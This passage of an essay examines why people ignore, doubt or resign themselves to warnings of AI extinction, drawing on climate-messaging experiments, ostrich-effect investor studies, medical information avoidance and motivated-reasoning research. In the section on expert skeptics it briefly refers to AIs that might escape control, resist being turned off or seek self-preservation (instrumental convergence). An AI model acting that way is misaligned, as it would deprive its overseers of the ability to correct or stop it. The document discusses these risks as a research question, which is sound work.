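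AI also has no equivalent of the private acts that climate surveys count. A climate fatalist may still insulate his house to save money, which blurs the link between fatalism and behavior, but hardly anyone goes to a meeting on AI extinction for a side benefit. If fatalism affects behavior at all, its effect on attendance at such meetings could be larger than anything Mayer and Smith measured. Their result on willingness to pay should carry over better, because supporting a costly rule is much the same act in both cases. AI campaigners would lose nothing by going without an equivalent of the personal carbon footprint, a popular climate tool. Telling people the size of their footprint failed to change their behavior in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), which also compared many strategies.

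A message about successful collective action may also work for AI. In the 63-country study, the message described the protection of the ozone layer in 1987 and protests that changed American energy policy, and it increased support for climate policy. In the ozone example, governments agreed to limit an industry, which is what many people who fear AI want. But the message didn't increase tree planting, so there is little reason to expect it to bring more people to AI campaign meetings.

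### Gradual harm and sudden extinction

Climate damage varies in severity, so even if the world misses one temperature target, stopping short of the next spares people harm. "It is too late" is therefore almost never a good reason to stop trying. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so someone who thinks AI will unavoidably cause it has no smaller catastrophe to aim for. Resignation would be more consistent with that belief than with the belief that the climate crisis is past fixing.

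The difference shrinks once people think in probabilities. Cutting the chance of extinction from 60% to 59% is worth a great deal, just as cutting warming by a tenth of a degree is. But a campaigner can show people a solar farm and count the tons of carbon it saves, while nobody can show them a one-point drop in the chance of extinction. AI also has no equivalent of the emissions figures that Hornsey and Fielding used in their messages.

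Their warning about good news should still hold. An announcement that AI companies have hired more safety researchers could reassure people without helping them understand what would make AI safe.

### Politics

Climate change has become a partisan issue over decades, and a proposed remedy can put people off as much as a threat can. In one American experiment, an alarming climate advertisement with a message about what people could achieve together lowered support for climate policy among right-leaning respondents. The AP-NORC poll and the Engagious dial tests suggest that AI does not yet divide people in this way.

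On that evidence, AI warnings should provoke less of a backlash than climate warnings. But in the 63-country study, the doom message reduced policy support among people who doubted climate change, and doubt about extinction from AI is much more common than doubt about climate change. Most voters in The Argument's poll did not call extinction from AI likely. If the effect depends on how strongly people already believe in the threat, a doom message about AI could backfire with much of its audience.

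The comparison fails if politics explains the result. People who doubt climate change often support a party that opposes climate policy, so they may have been reacting to a familiar opponent rather than an implausible claim. Cost may also matter, because the climate policies included taxes on fuel and meat, while safety standards for AI companies would have little visible cost for most people. Researchers could separate the three explanations by giving an AI doom message to people who have never heard AI discussed as a party issue, then asking them about both a cheap rule and an expensive one. This would work best soon, before the parties take sides on AI.

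## Information avoidance and the ostrich effect

The people in the climate experiments had agreed to read whatever the researchers gave them. Outside an experiment, people can avoid a doom message, as Tomas did when he switched off the radio at the word "extinction". A message he hasn't heard can't make him fatalistic or persuade him to write a letter. Much of the best evidence on this behavior comes from investors, because websites record every time they check their accounts.

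### Investors who stop looking

Galai and Sade (2006), in *The "ostrich effect" and the relationship between the liquidity and the yields*, compared Israeli treasury bills with bank deposits of equal risk. Investors can sell a treasury bill at any time, but a deposit ties up their money, so deposits should pay more. They paid less, and the gap was wider in uncertain periods. Taxes, risk and transaction costs couldn't account for it. Galai and Sade suggested that easily traded assets come with a steady flow of market news, and that investors gave up some of their return to avoid seeing it. The name refers to the myth that ostriches deal with danger by pretending it isn't there.

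Galai and Sade observed yields but not what investors looked at. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, counted how often people checked their accounts. They used "ostrich effect" as it is used here, to mean looking at information less often when it is expected to be bad. A saver who hears that the stock market has fallen can guess that his fund is down, but he has to log in to find out by how much.

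The Swedish data covered a state pension system from January 2002 to October 2004, with an average of 10,903 logins a day. Subtracting the changes people made to their investments gave an estimate of how many had only looked at their accounts. The American data came from the investment company Vanguard, which had about 417,000 logins a day between January 2006 and June 2008. When the stock index was one percentage point higher relative to its average over the previous four days, 120 to 140 more Swedes looked at their accounts, just over 1% of the daily average. Vanguard had 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, or 4% to 6%.

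People might also check their portfolios more in rising markets because newspapers cover those markets more, or because they want to buy. Karlsson and colleagues knew of no evidence that coverage was lopsided in this way. They tested the second explanation with the Swedish data. Look-ups had a correlation of 0.35 with the index when trades were held constant, while trades had a correlation of only 0.04 with the index when look-ups were held constant.

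These daily totals can't show who stopped looking. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2016) followed 100,000 individual retirement accounts at Vanguard through 2007 and 2008. Logins were 9.5% lower on days after the Dow Jones index had fallen. They also fell when investors expected prices to swing more. Each additional front-page article about the stock market in the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* raised logins by about 4%, but the ostrich effect remained after the researchers took this coverage into account.

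A better test used people who owned no stocks. If ostriches are avoiding bad news about their own money, these people should not behave like them when the stock market falls. Among all accounts with a pattern clear enough to classify, 79% belonged to ostriches and 21% to people who looked more after a fall. Among accounts without stocks, 33% belonged to ostriches and 67% to people who looked more. Sicherman's team suggests that a rising market may be bad news for people who missed the gains.

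The ostrich effect has limits. Many investors showed no clear pattern, and a one-day drop of more than about 3% brought more logins than a day on which the market hadn't moved. Many people logged in during the crash of late 2008, although they must have expected bad news. Gherzi and colleagues (2014) also found, in a small group of survey respondents, that attention rose after large moves in either direction, and named this the meerkat effect. Sicherman's team thinks both effects are real and that curiosity, or the need to make a decision, outweighs avoidance when the news is extreme.

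### Why bad news can be worth avoiding

In standard economics, information is valuable because it leads to better decisions, and someone who can't use it can ignore it without harm. So nobody should turn down free information, except for strategic reasons. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a different theory, in which beliefs themselves bring pleasure or pain. It opens with Othello's complaint that a man who doesn't miss what a thief took has lost nothing until someone tells him.

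"Information Avoidance" (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts avoidance as active only if the person knows the information exists and would refuse it even if it were free. Someone who has never heard of Hubinger's estimate is therefore not actively avoiding it, and neither is someone who skips a long article about it because he is busy.

Karlsson and colleagues explain the ostrich effect with a model in which knowing bad news for certain makes it hurt more but also lets a person get used to it sooner. Suppose the evening news implies that a saver has lost $1,000, that certainty makes a loss hurt 50% more, and that someone who doesn't check his account gets used to only 80% of the loss before the annual statement arrives. Leaving aside his attitude to risk, checking causes him 1,500 units of pain today and none later. If he doesn't check, he suffers 1,000 today and 200 when the statement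 arrives, so not checking is better by 300. If the news implies a gain of $1,000, the same figures measure pleasure instead of pain, and he should check.

The saver eventually receives a statement, but nobody sends Tomas one about AI, so he may never have to face the 200 unless a catastrophe happens. By this reasoning, avoidance should be more attractive with AI than with money.

### When a warning is worth hearing

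The saver's example leaves out what he could do with the information. Suppose that hearing a warning costs a person dread, D. Acting on it brings a benefit, B, with probability p that the action helps. If he would act on the warning once he heard it, the expected benefit of listening is p × B, so he should listen only if

pB > D.

A man gets a letter offering to check his blood pressure. He would pay $10 (D) to avoid the worry, and treatment would be worth $5,000 (B) to him. He thinks there is a 10% chance (p) that he will need treatment and that it will work. The expected benefit, pB, is $500, far more than $10, so he opens the letter. He would throw it away only if he thought the chance was below D/B, or 0.2%.

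Now suppose Tomas would also pay $10 to be spared an evening of dread about AI. All he could do is write a letter like Omar's, which would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.00005 of a percentage point, or one chance in two million. He would have to value his own survival at more than $20 million for the warning to be worth hearing. When p is this close to zero, even a little dread is enough to make a self-interested person avoid the subject.

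For a fatalist, p is exactly zero, so the benefit is zero no matter how much he values survival. Under the formula, Ruth has no reason to listen if she feels any dread. Fatalism can therefore cause avoidance, but Tomas may avoid the subject without being a fatalist, because his dread is strong.

The result changes if he cares about other people. One chance in two million of saving eight billion lives is worth 4,000 lives on average, and many people would accept an evening of dread to save that many. A warning may also help with private decisions, such as whether to retrain, which are much more likely to make a difference than a letter to a legislator. People also want information out of curiosity. In one experiment that Golman's team reviews, participants paid to learn a fact that could not affect their decision.

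Witte's model makes a similar prediction, since p is close to what she calls efficacy. Karlsson and colleagues note that the economist Andrew Caplin drew on her work in 2003 for a model in which people willfully ignore health warnings that are too threatening. But the formula treats avoidance as a choice, whereas Witte thought that people who avoid a threat don't know they are doing so. Tomas has probably never calculated anything, and may just have learned that the subject makes him feel bad and that nothing comes of it.

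### Medical tests

Medical tests offer a way to check the formula because some diseases are treatable and others are not. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) pooled 92 studies and six survey datasets with 564,497 people in 25 countries. About 30% avoided medical information or were likely to.

| Disease | Treatment | Share avoiding information | 95% confidence interval |
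|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Manageable | 24% | 13% to 36% |
| Cancer | Often treatable | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| HIV | Treatable | 32% | 25% to 39% |
| Huntington's disease | Incurable | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Incurable | 41% | 2% to 81% |

The order matches the formula's prediction, but the intervals overlap, and the Alzheimer's figure is very uncertain because it comes from only three studies. Incurable diseases are also more frightening, so the pattern could come from a larger D rather than a smaller p.

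In an experiment described by Golman and colleagues, Yaniv, Benador and Sagi (2004) varied whether a genetic condition was treatable, how common it was and how accurate the test for it was. Between 33% and 47% of people were willing to take the test when there was no treatment, and between 80% and 93% when there was one. The condition's prevalence and the test's accuracy made no difference. This is the strongest evidence here that a remedy makes people more willing to hear bad news.

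A third or more still wanted the test when nothing could be done. When researchers offered people a test for two incurable herpes viruses, 5% gave up $10 to avoid the result for the milder one and 16% for the more serious one. On this evidence, avoidance is more common when action has almost no chance of helping, but it is not the usual response.

Some of the avoidance in the pooled figures is not defensive. Offer's team counts people who don't return for their HIV test results. In an American survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test had not gone back for the result. Only 23% of these, or about 4% of everyone tested, said fear was the reason. Others may have been ashamed to admit fear, so the share who stayed away out of fear is probably above 4%, but almost certainly below 18%.

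Offer and colleagues also found that avoidance correlated with fatalism at 0.20 and with self-efficacy at −0.28. Both correlations are in the direction the formula predicts, but fatalism accounts for only about 4% of the variation in avoidance. Feeling overloaded with information correlated with avoidance more strongly than fatalism did, at 0.26.

People who avoid information about a risk do not necessarily expect the worst. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease never take the test, and Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that they make the same kinds of life decisions as people who have tested negative. If people who avoid warnings about AI behave similarly, they will save for retirement as if AI posed no danger, while people who expect a catastrophe might see less point in saving.

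### Asking people whether they avoid information

Researchers can also ask people about avoidance. In *Measuring Information Preferences*, Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2019) identify a scale by Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd (2016) as the only earlier direct measure that works across different situations. Their own scale asks whether people want information about health, consumer finance and personal characteristics that may be unpleasant but could improve later decisions. They report testing it on more than 2,300 people.

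*COVID-19 Information Avoidance Scale* (Siebenhaar, Köther and Alpers, 2020) adapts Howell and Shepperd's scale to the pandemic and shows what an AI version might look like. The item "I feel better, when I learn less new information about COVID-19" would come close to measuring D if "the risk of an AI catastrophe" replaced "COVID-19". Another item, "I limit the amount of information I receive about COVID-19", would also apply to people who read one good article a week because that is enough for them.

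In a third item, which the researchers reverse-score, respondents rate how much they agree that knowing more helps them deal with the situation. For AI, this item measures p. Omar might disagree with it because reading about extinction doesn't help him in daily life, yet still read every article. A researcher who kept the item could not use the scale to test whether a low p causes avoidance, because the scale would already include p.

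*Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic* reports a survey of 1,059 people in which distress caused by information was the strongest predictor of avoiding it. Younger people and those who trusted their sources less also avoided more information. With these factors held constant, people who were generally more anxious avoided slightly less. General anxiety may therefore keep people reading, even though distress about the news itself leads them to avoid it.

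### News avoidance

More people are avoiding the news in general. *Bad News Overload?* (Richter, 2026) reports that 42% of respondents across 48 countries said in 2026 that they sometimes or often actively avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017, when the Reuters Institute at Oxford first asked the question for its annual *Digital News Report*. Clear Europe reports that the share who are very or extremely interested in news has fallen by 13 points since 2021, and that trust in news stands at 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015.

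*Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* (Singh, 2026) lists the reasons people gave for avoiding the news in the 2025 report, which found that 40% did so. The most common was its effect on their mood (39%), followed by the amount of news (31%), too much coverage of war and conflict (30%) and too much coverage of politics (29%). These are presumably percentages of avoiders, since otherwise nearly every avoider would have named mood. If so, about 16% of all respondents (39% of 40%) avoided the news because it made them feel bad.

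Only the first reason clearly fits the ostrich effect. People who mention the amount of news are worn out, and those who mention war or politics may be upset or bored. Avoiding the news "sometimes" could also be as little as turning off the radio at dinner. None of the four reasons is about AI, so the figures show only that warnings about AI have to reach an audience that is harder to reach than it was in 2017.

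### Attention to AI warnings

Americans do not seem to have tuned out the AI warnings of September 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, reported by The Straits Times, 69% said they had followed the news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown. If Americans avoid the news at the same 42% rate as people elsewhere, the two groups add up to 111%, so at least 11% of Americans avoid the news but followed this story.

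The 69% doesn't rule out an ostrich effect. People like to say they follow the news, and someone who says so may have seen only one headline. The news also included a remedy, a slowdown, and people should be least likely to avoid alarming news when it comes with a remedy. These were also exceptional weeks, and people may avoid bad news less at such times. Investors' logins rose and fell with the market in the calm of 2007, but many people logged in during the crash of late 2008. A poll in a quiet month would be better evidence of whether people avoid the subject.

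Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people had searched the internet for "AI extinction", which could be a sign of avoidance. But people might also not search because they were not interested, or because the warnings had already reached them through social media.

Using AI less is different from avoiding warnings about it. The 42% of British adults who limit their use of AI mostly do so for other reasons. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) lists the two most common as concern about privacy and security (29%) and a preference for working as they do now (22%). Someone might also stop using a chatbot because she has sought out and read warnings about AI.

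Some people do the opposite of Tomas and read alarming news for hours, a habit now called doomscrolling. The 21% of classifiable investors who looked more after a market fall resemble them. Reading more can be danger control if it helps a person decide what to do. It can also be fear control if she is searching for an article that will reassure her and does nothing about the danger. We can't tell which it is from the number of articles she reads, but we might from what she does afterwards.

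Compulsive reading by some people can also hide avoidance by others in audience figures. Suppose that 100 people each read two articles a week about AI risk. After an alarming week, 30 of them stop, 10 start reading eight each, and 60 carry on as before. The total is still 200 articles, so an editor would need data on individual readers to see that 30 people had stopped.

### Rational ignorance and fatigue

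A person may also ignore AI warnings because reading takes time and the knowledge would be of no use to him. Economists call this rational ignorance. He should read a warning only if the expected benefit exceeds the dread it would cause plus the value of his time. If he has almost no chance of benefiting, he won't read it even if he feels no dread, so low readership among people who doubt that they can change anything doesn't prove that they are afraid. Fatigue is a different reason, since a tired reader may have wanted the information at first and then had too much of it.

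Researchers could separate the three by offering each person equal pay to read an alarming article about AI, a reassuring one about AI, or a dull one on another subject, and letting them refuse any article.

| Reason for not reading | Alarming AI article | Reassuring AI article | Dull article on another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive avoidance | Refuses | Reads | Reads |
| Rational ignorance | Reads | Reads | Reads |
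| Fatigue with AI news | Refuses | Refuses | Reads |

The pay has to cover the reader's time but not outweigh the dread. Someone who thinks reassuring articles are propaganda may refuse them and so look tired when he isn't. People will also have mixed motives. Britain's Disengaged Traditionalists, most of whom are concerned about AI but rarely think about it, could fall into any row. This kind of experiment would show how many are in each.

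### What an ostrich effect for AI would look like

This experiment would detect avoidance at one moment, but an ostrich effect is a change over time, in which the same people look less when they expect bad news. News alerts on a phone could show it because they work much like the stock market reports in Karlsson's study. Readers get a hint from the headline without doing anything, and have to tap on it to learn more.

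A newspaper could have independent judges rate each AI headline as good, neutral or bad news about the danger, without seeing how many people opened it. It could then compare how often the same subscribers opened the good and the bad ones. If it sent alerts to 100,000 subscribers and 5,000 opened an ordinary one, an effect as large as the 9.5% that Sicherman's team found would mean about 475 fewer readers, five times the standard error of the difference between two such alerts. But some stories are more interesting than others, so the newspaper would need dozens of alerts of each kind.

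It would also have to account for how prominently other media covered each story, since front-page coverage raised investors' logins. It should analyze very alarming days separately, because curiosity may outweigh avoidance then, as it did in the crash.

As a further check, subscribers who had said in an earlier survey that they didn't believe the warnings could serve as a comparison group, like the investors without stocks. They should have little to dread, so they should open the bad headlines about as often as the good ones. If they skipped the bad headlines as much as the worried subscribers did, the headlines were probably just dull or repetitive. If only the worried subscribers stopped opening them, that would be good evidence of an ostrich effect. Researchers could then add a believable remedy to a random selection of the bad headlines to test whether a higher p brings those readers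 back.

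## Denial: telling motivated disbelief from reasoned doubt

When Gareth calls the warnings about AI a sales pitch, he may be showing motivated disbelief or ordinary doubt. Psychologists have been trying to tell the two apart since the 1980s, often by studying how people respond to warnings about coffee.

### Coffee drinkers and the caffeine warning

In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave people an article, supposedly from a medical journal, which claimed that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who were not said to be at risk, consumption made no difference. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious.

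In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that wishes affect beliefs through ordinary reasoning, by influencing which beliefs people call to mind and how strictly they weigh the evidence. She also argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it. A coffee drinker who can find nothing wrong with a study linking coffee to illness should therefore end up accepting it. This also makes denial hard to recognize, because a person in denial will have reasons to offer, just as an honest doubter does.

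Judging evidence harshly doesn't prove a motive either. Suppose two readers see an article claiming that caffeine causes a disease. Both think the author is equally likely to be careful, and so right 90% of the time, or careless, and so right 50% of the time. Before reading, the first reader put the chance that caffeine causes the disease at 50%, and the second put it at 5%. For the second reader, a careful author would make this claim with a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, and a careless one with a probability of 0.5. Even if he has no wish for caffeine to be safe, he should now think there is a 0.14/(0.14 + 0.5) = 22% chance that she was careful. By the same calculation, the first reader should stay at 50%.

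Coffee drinkers could be like the second reader, since many have drunk coffee for years and feel fine. Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken addressed this problem in *Defensive Processing of Personally Relevant Health Messages* (1992) by recruiting people for whom a health threat was relevant and people for whom it was not, and matching the two groups on how strongly they already believed in the threat. After reading about it, the people for whom it was relevant believed in it less than the others did. They showed no sign of having paid less attention, but they read the threatening parts in a biased way and were more critical of the evidence for the threat. Matching people on their stated beliefs is never perfect, but different starting beliefs are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

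This result has held up fairly well. Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000) cite four studies, including Kunda's and Liberman and Chaiken's, in which health messages tended to be least persuasive to the people they concerned most. *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing* reports later experiments on caffeine and on olestra, a fat substitute. Again, the people at risk were less persuaded, and they also thought the danger was less severe and the remedy less effective. Getting them to think further about the consequences made them less defensive.

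### Dire messages and unwelcome solutions

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested a more specific motive in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). Many people believe that the world is basically just and that people get what they deserve. Climate change threatens children who did nothing to cause it, so people who hold this belief strongly have an extra reason to reject warnings about it. In the first experiment, 97 students read one of two news articles on global warming. Both opened with the same scientific findings, but one ended with devastation and the other with possible solutions. The dire ending made students who believed strongly in a just world more skeptical about global warming, while the hopeful ending made students less skeptical regardless of how strongly they held that belief.

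Both articles presented the same evidence, so the endings must have made the difference. But the dire ending was more frightening and also offered no remedy, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

In the second experiment, 45 people unscrambled sentences that described the world as either just or unjust, then watched alarming videos about climate change. Those given the just-world sentences were more skeptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known effects of such sentence tasks. Both experiments had small samples. By the rule of thumb for group sizes given earlier, a comparison of two groups of 48 reliably detects only differences of nearly 0.6 standard deviations or more, and an effect confined to some readers is even harder to detect.

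Larger studies suggest that such backfires are uncommon. The doom message in the 63-country study did not lower average belief in climate change, and it reduced support for climate policy only among doubters. Vlasceanu's team didn't analyze belief in a just world, so this was not a replication. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested factual corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and none made people believe the false claim more firmly. Corrections are different from warnings of catastrophe, but a frightening message probably fails to persuade people much more often than it pushes them the other way.

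Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay looked at a different motive in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They gave Americans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures, followed by different remedies. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted. When the remedy relied on the free market, 55% did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats.

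Liberals showed the same tendency when Campbell and Kay asked about violent home break-ins. Those who favored strict gun control thought break-ins were less common when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. The effect is more believable because it appeared on both sides of politics and on more than one issue. However, readers may use the proposed solution as a clue to who wrote the text. A Republican who sees a call for a carbon tax may conclude that a political opponent chose the figures, and it is reasonable to trust an opponent's figures less.

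### The charge against AI skeptics

Some people who expect AI to cause extinction attribute disbelief to denial. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most people reject the case for extinction because they "can't emotionally handle what it means". On this account, responses such as "There are too many unknowns" are psychological defense mechanisms, not logical objections.

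The essay takes jokes, silence, a flat "Yeah, I read it" and even reasoned objections as signs of avoidance, so only agreement could count against its theory. It also treats extinction as inevitable and regards people who speak of a risk as clinging to a false sense of agency, which would put Coxon and Hubinger in denial too.

It is still plausible that some people reject warnings of AI extinction because the warnings frighten them. Extinction would be much worse than fibrocystic disease, the breast condition in several of the caffeine studies, and if people judge evidence harshly to protect a coffee habit, they may well do the same to protect their hope of a future. But the coffee studies could compare drinkers with people who had nothing to fear, and no such group exists for extinction, which would affect everyone.

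### The reasons skeptics give

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their doubts. He based the survey's statements on the main objections in another researcher's 42 interviews with AI experts. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement before reading anything, and each group's average answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

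| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

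Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and 9% of participants were safety researchers, so the averages are rough. Still, the answers show that many skeptics have specific objections about when AGI will arrive and whether it could escape control.

The same doubts come up in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. Ten guests argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others said that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it is designed rather than evolved. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AIs much as spam filters block junk mail, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone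 to gain a lasting advantage.

Some experts distrust the forecasts. One of Field's respondents objected that a reading extrapolated from a graph, because the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually produce transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited to estimate the chance of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in the risk. He declined before the survey had any results, so he can't have been reacting to an unwelcome finding from it, though he did know the earlier surveys.

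Koçak and colleagues also paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction to find the claims on which the two sides first disagreed. They found 7,526 pairs of conclusions that contradicted each other.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all the claims made |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
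| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy says permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more.

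These findings don't rule out motivated disbelief. Koçak's team analyzed the arguments speakers gave, which may not be why they hold their views, and Kunda's limit implies that motivated people will produce respectable arguments. Wishes can also influence forecasts and causal claims more easily than beliefs about present facts, because the evidence is thinner. But pessimists rely on such claims too, and Koçak's team found that within a topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of claims.

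Field attributes much of the skepticism to unfamiliarity. Of the experts familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it, and someone who finds it terrifying may avoid the subject, so unfamiliarity could be a result of disbelief as well as a cause. The link between unfamiliarity and skepticism is also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, correlated at only −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated.

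Another figure in the survey is hard to reconcile with denial. Although 43% of the experts called catastrophic risks overstated, 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% said both. These people evidently think the danger is real but smaller than some claim. Field suggests that defensiveness may partly explain why the passages he gave the experts barely changed their views, but people who had made up their minds for good reasons would react the same way.

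### Who rejects catastrophic views

Among the public, disbelief is associated with certain personality traits. For *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, half of whom were assigned to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes beforehand. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more agreeable, more at ease socially and more familiar with technology had more favorable views of AI's effect on society, while lonelier and more neurotic people had less favorable ones.

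If people rejected the warnings because they found them unbearable, one might expect the most easily frightened to reject them most. Instead, people who scored higher on neuroticism tended to reject them less. That isn't conclusive evidence against denial, since people who are good at shutting out threats may score low on neuroticism for that very reason. The pattern could mean that contented people shut out bad news or that anxious people exaggerate it, and personality scores can't show who is right about AI.

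The statements also measured worry, not probability. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI takeover may truthfully say they don't worry about it. The survey was also conducted three years before the warnings of September 2026, so it can't show how people responded to them.

### Risk to society and risk to oneself

In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6% of Americans chose one of the top two answers ("very or extremely risky" in the summary) when asked how risky AI will be for society. Fewer did so when asked about the risk to the average American (34.7%) or to themselves (24.1%). This difference does not necessarily mean that people accept the danger in general but deny that it could kill them.

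The question was about AI in general, however, and never mentioned extinction. The introduction that respondents read gave self-driving cars and apps that recommend music as examples of AI. Someone thinking about such things can reasonably expect AI to pose more risk to society than to herself. If AI eliminated one job in ten, it would be a disaster for society, but most workers would keep their jobs, and retired people would have none to lose. Fake videos might wreck an election without fooling the person answering the question.

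Extinction can't be worse for society than for its members, so a respondent who had it in mind and thought consistently would give both questions the same rating. The gap between the ratings suggests that many people were thinking about something else.

People may be engaging in some wishful thinking when they compare themselves with the average American. If everyone judged their own risk accurately, the answers about "you personally" should, taken together, roughly match those about the average American, but they are clearly lower. The answers on benefits show no such gap, with 25.3% expecting AI to be very beneficial for themselves and 22.7% for the average American, so people do not simply expect AI to affect others more. Perhaps people are too optimistic about avoiding scams or keeping their jobs, like the homeowners in Witte's radon example, but that is different from denying the risk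 of extinction.

*Study Report*, a smaller survey by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found the same pattern. In October 2025, 403 Americans said how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. 43% were more concerned about society, 2.4% about themselves, and 54% were equally concerned about both.

Pollsters could look for denial of extinction by asking people the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050, and then the chance that it will kill them personally by then. The second number should be lower only to the extent that they might die of something else first. A healthy 30-year-old who answers 20% to the first question and 2% to the second has either misunderstood the questions or is treating himself as an exception.

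### Motives for believing in doom

People who doubt the danger accuse believers of bad motives too. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists failed prophecies such as the population bomb and peak oil, and asks why people make such claims about AI, "not whether they are right, since they are not". *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, attributes the belief partly to incentives for doomsaying. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling" and says they could sell useful products without talk of catastrophe.

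Such motives do exist. Alarm can sell books and attract donations, and a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Believing in doom can also be gratifying, because the believer belongs to a small group who see what others can't face. A. Nobody's essay places its writer in such a group. Fatalism can even be a relief, because if Ruth is right that nothing will help, she was right to stay home from the meeting.

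In Field's table, people in industry are the most likely to call the risks overstated, and safety researchers are the least likely. Both groups may believe what suits them, since the first group's work depends on building AI and the second's depends on the risks being real. It's at least as likely, though, that people chose their careers because of what they already believed.

The same ambiguity arises with people's wishes about the future. Experts in Field's survey who wanted AGI soon scored 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, and those who never wanted it scored 1.8. Eagerness for AGI may make people overrate the off switch, as Campbell and Kay's work would suggest. But the belief may also come first, since people who think the off switch will work have less reason to delay AGI.

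Both sides use history selectively. Yudkowsky and Soares, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, say that history is full of catastrophic risks that people minimized and ignored. CSIS's list contains only warnings that came to nothing. Working out how often such warnings come true would require a complete list, compiled without regard to how they turned out.

A person's motives matter when we have to take his word for something. Suppose an executive would call his company's AI safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance of danger should lower that only to about 9.5% after hearing him. His assurance is very weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger. Likewise, a warning from a campaigner who would sound the alarm in either case is not evidence of danger or of safety. If the executive gives an argument, for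 instance that his engineers can always shut the system down, his salary has no bearing on whether they can, and calling him a denier doesn't answer the argument.

### Tests that separate motive from evidence

In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez had people use a strip of paper to test their saliva for a deficiency that the researchers had invented. The strip never changed color. Some people had been told that this meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who got the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Everyone saw the same evidence and nobody had heard of the deficiency before, so the difference can't come from the evidence or from earlier beliefs about the deficiency.

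An invented danger from AI would not work as well, because nearly everyone already has some opinion about AI. A better test would give all readers the same claim about extinction, the same evidence and the same probability, and vary only how frightening the account is. Half would get a dry statement that AI could cause human extinction, and half would also get a vivid description of what people would experience. The description adds no evidence, so it gives readers no good reason to think the evidence is weaker. If those who read it judge the evidence to be weaker than the others do, fear is probably responsible.

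A lurid passage might also make a reader think the writer is manipulative. To limit this, the researchers should say that they added the description themselves, and ask separately about the quality of the evidence and the honesty of the original writer. They should also run the test on believers, some of whom may rate the evidence more highly when it comes with a frightening story. That would also be motivated or emotional reasoning, in the opposite direction.

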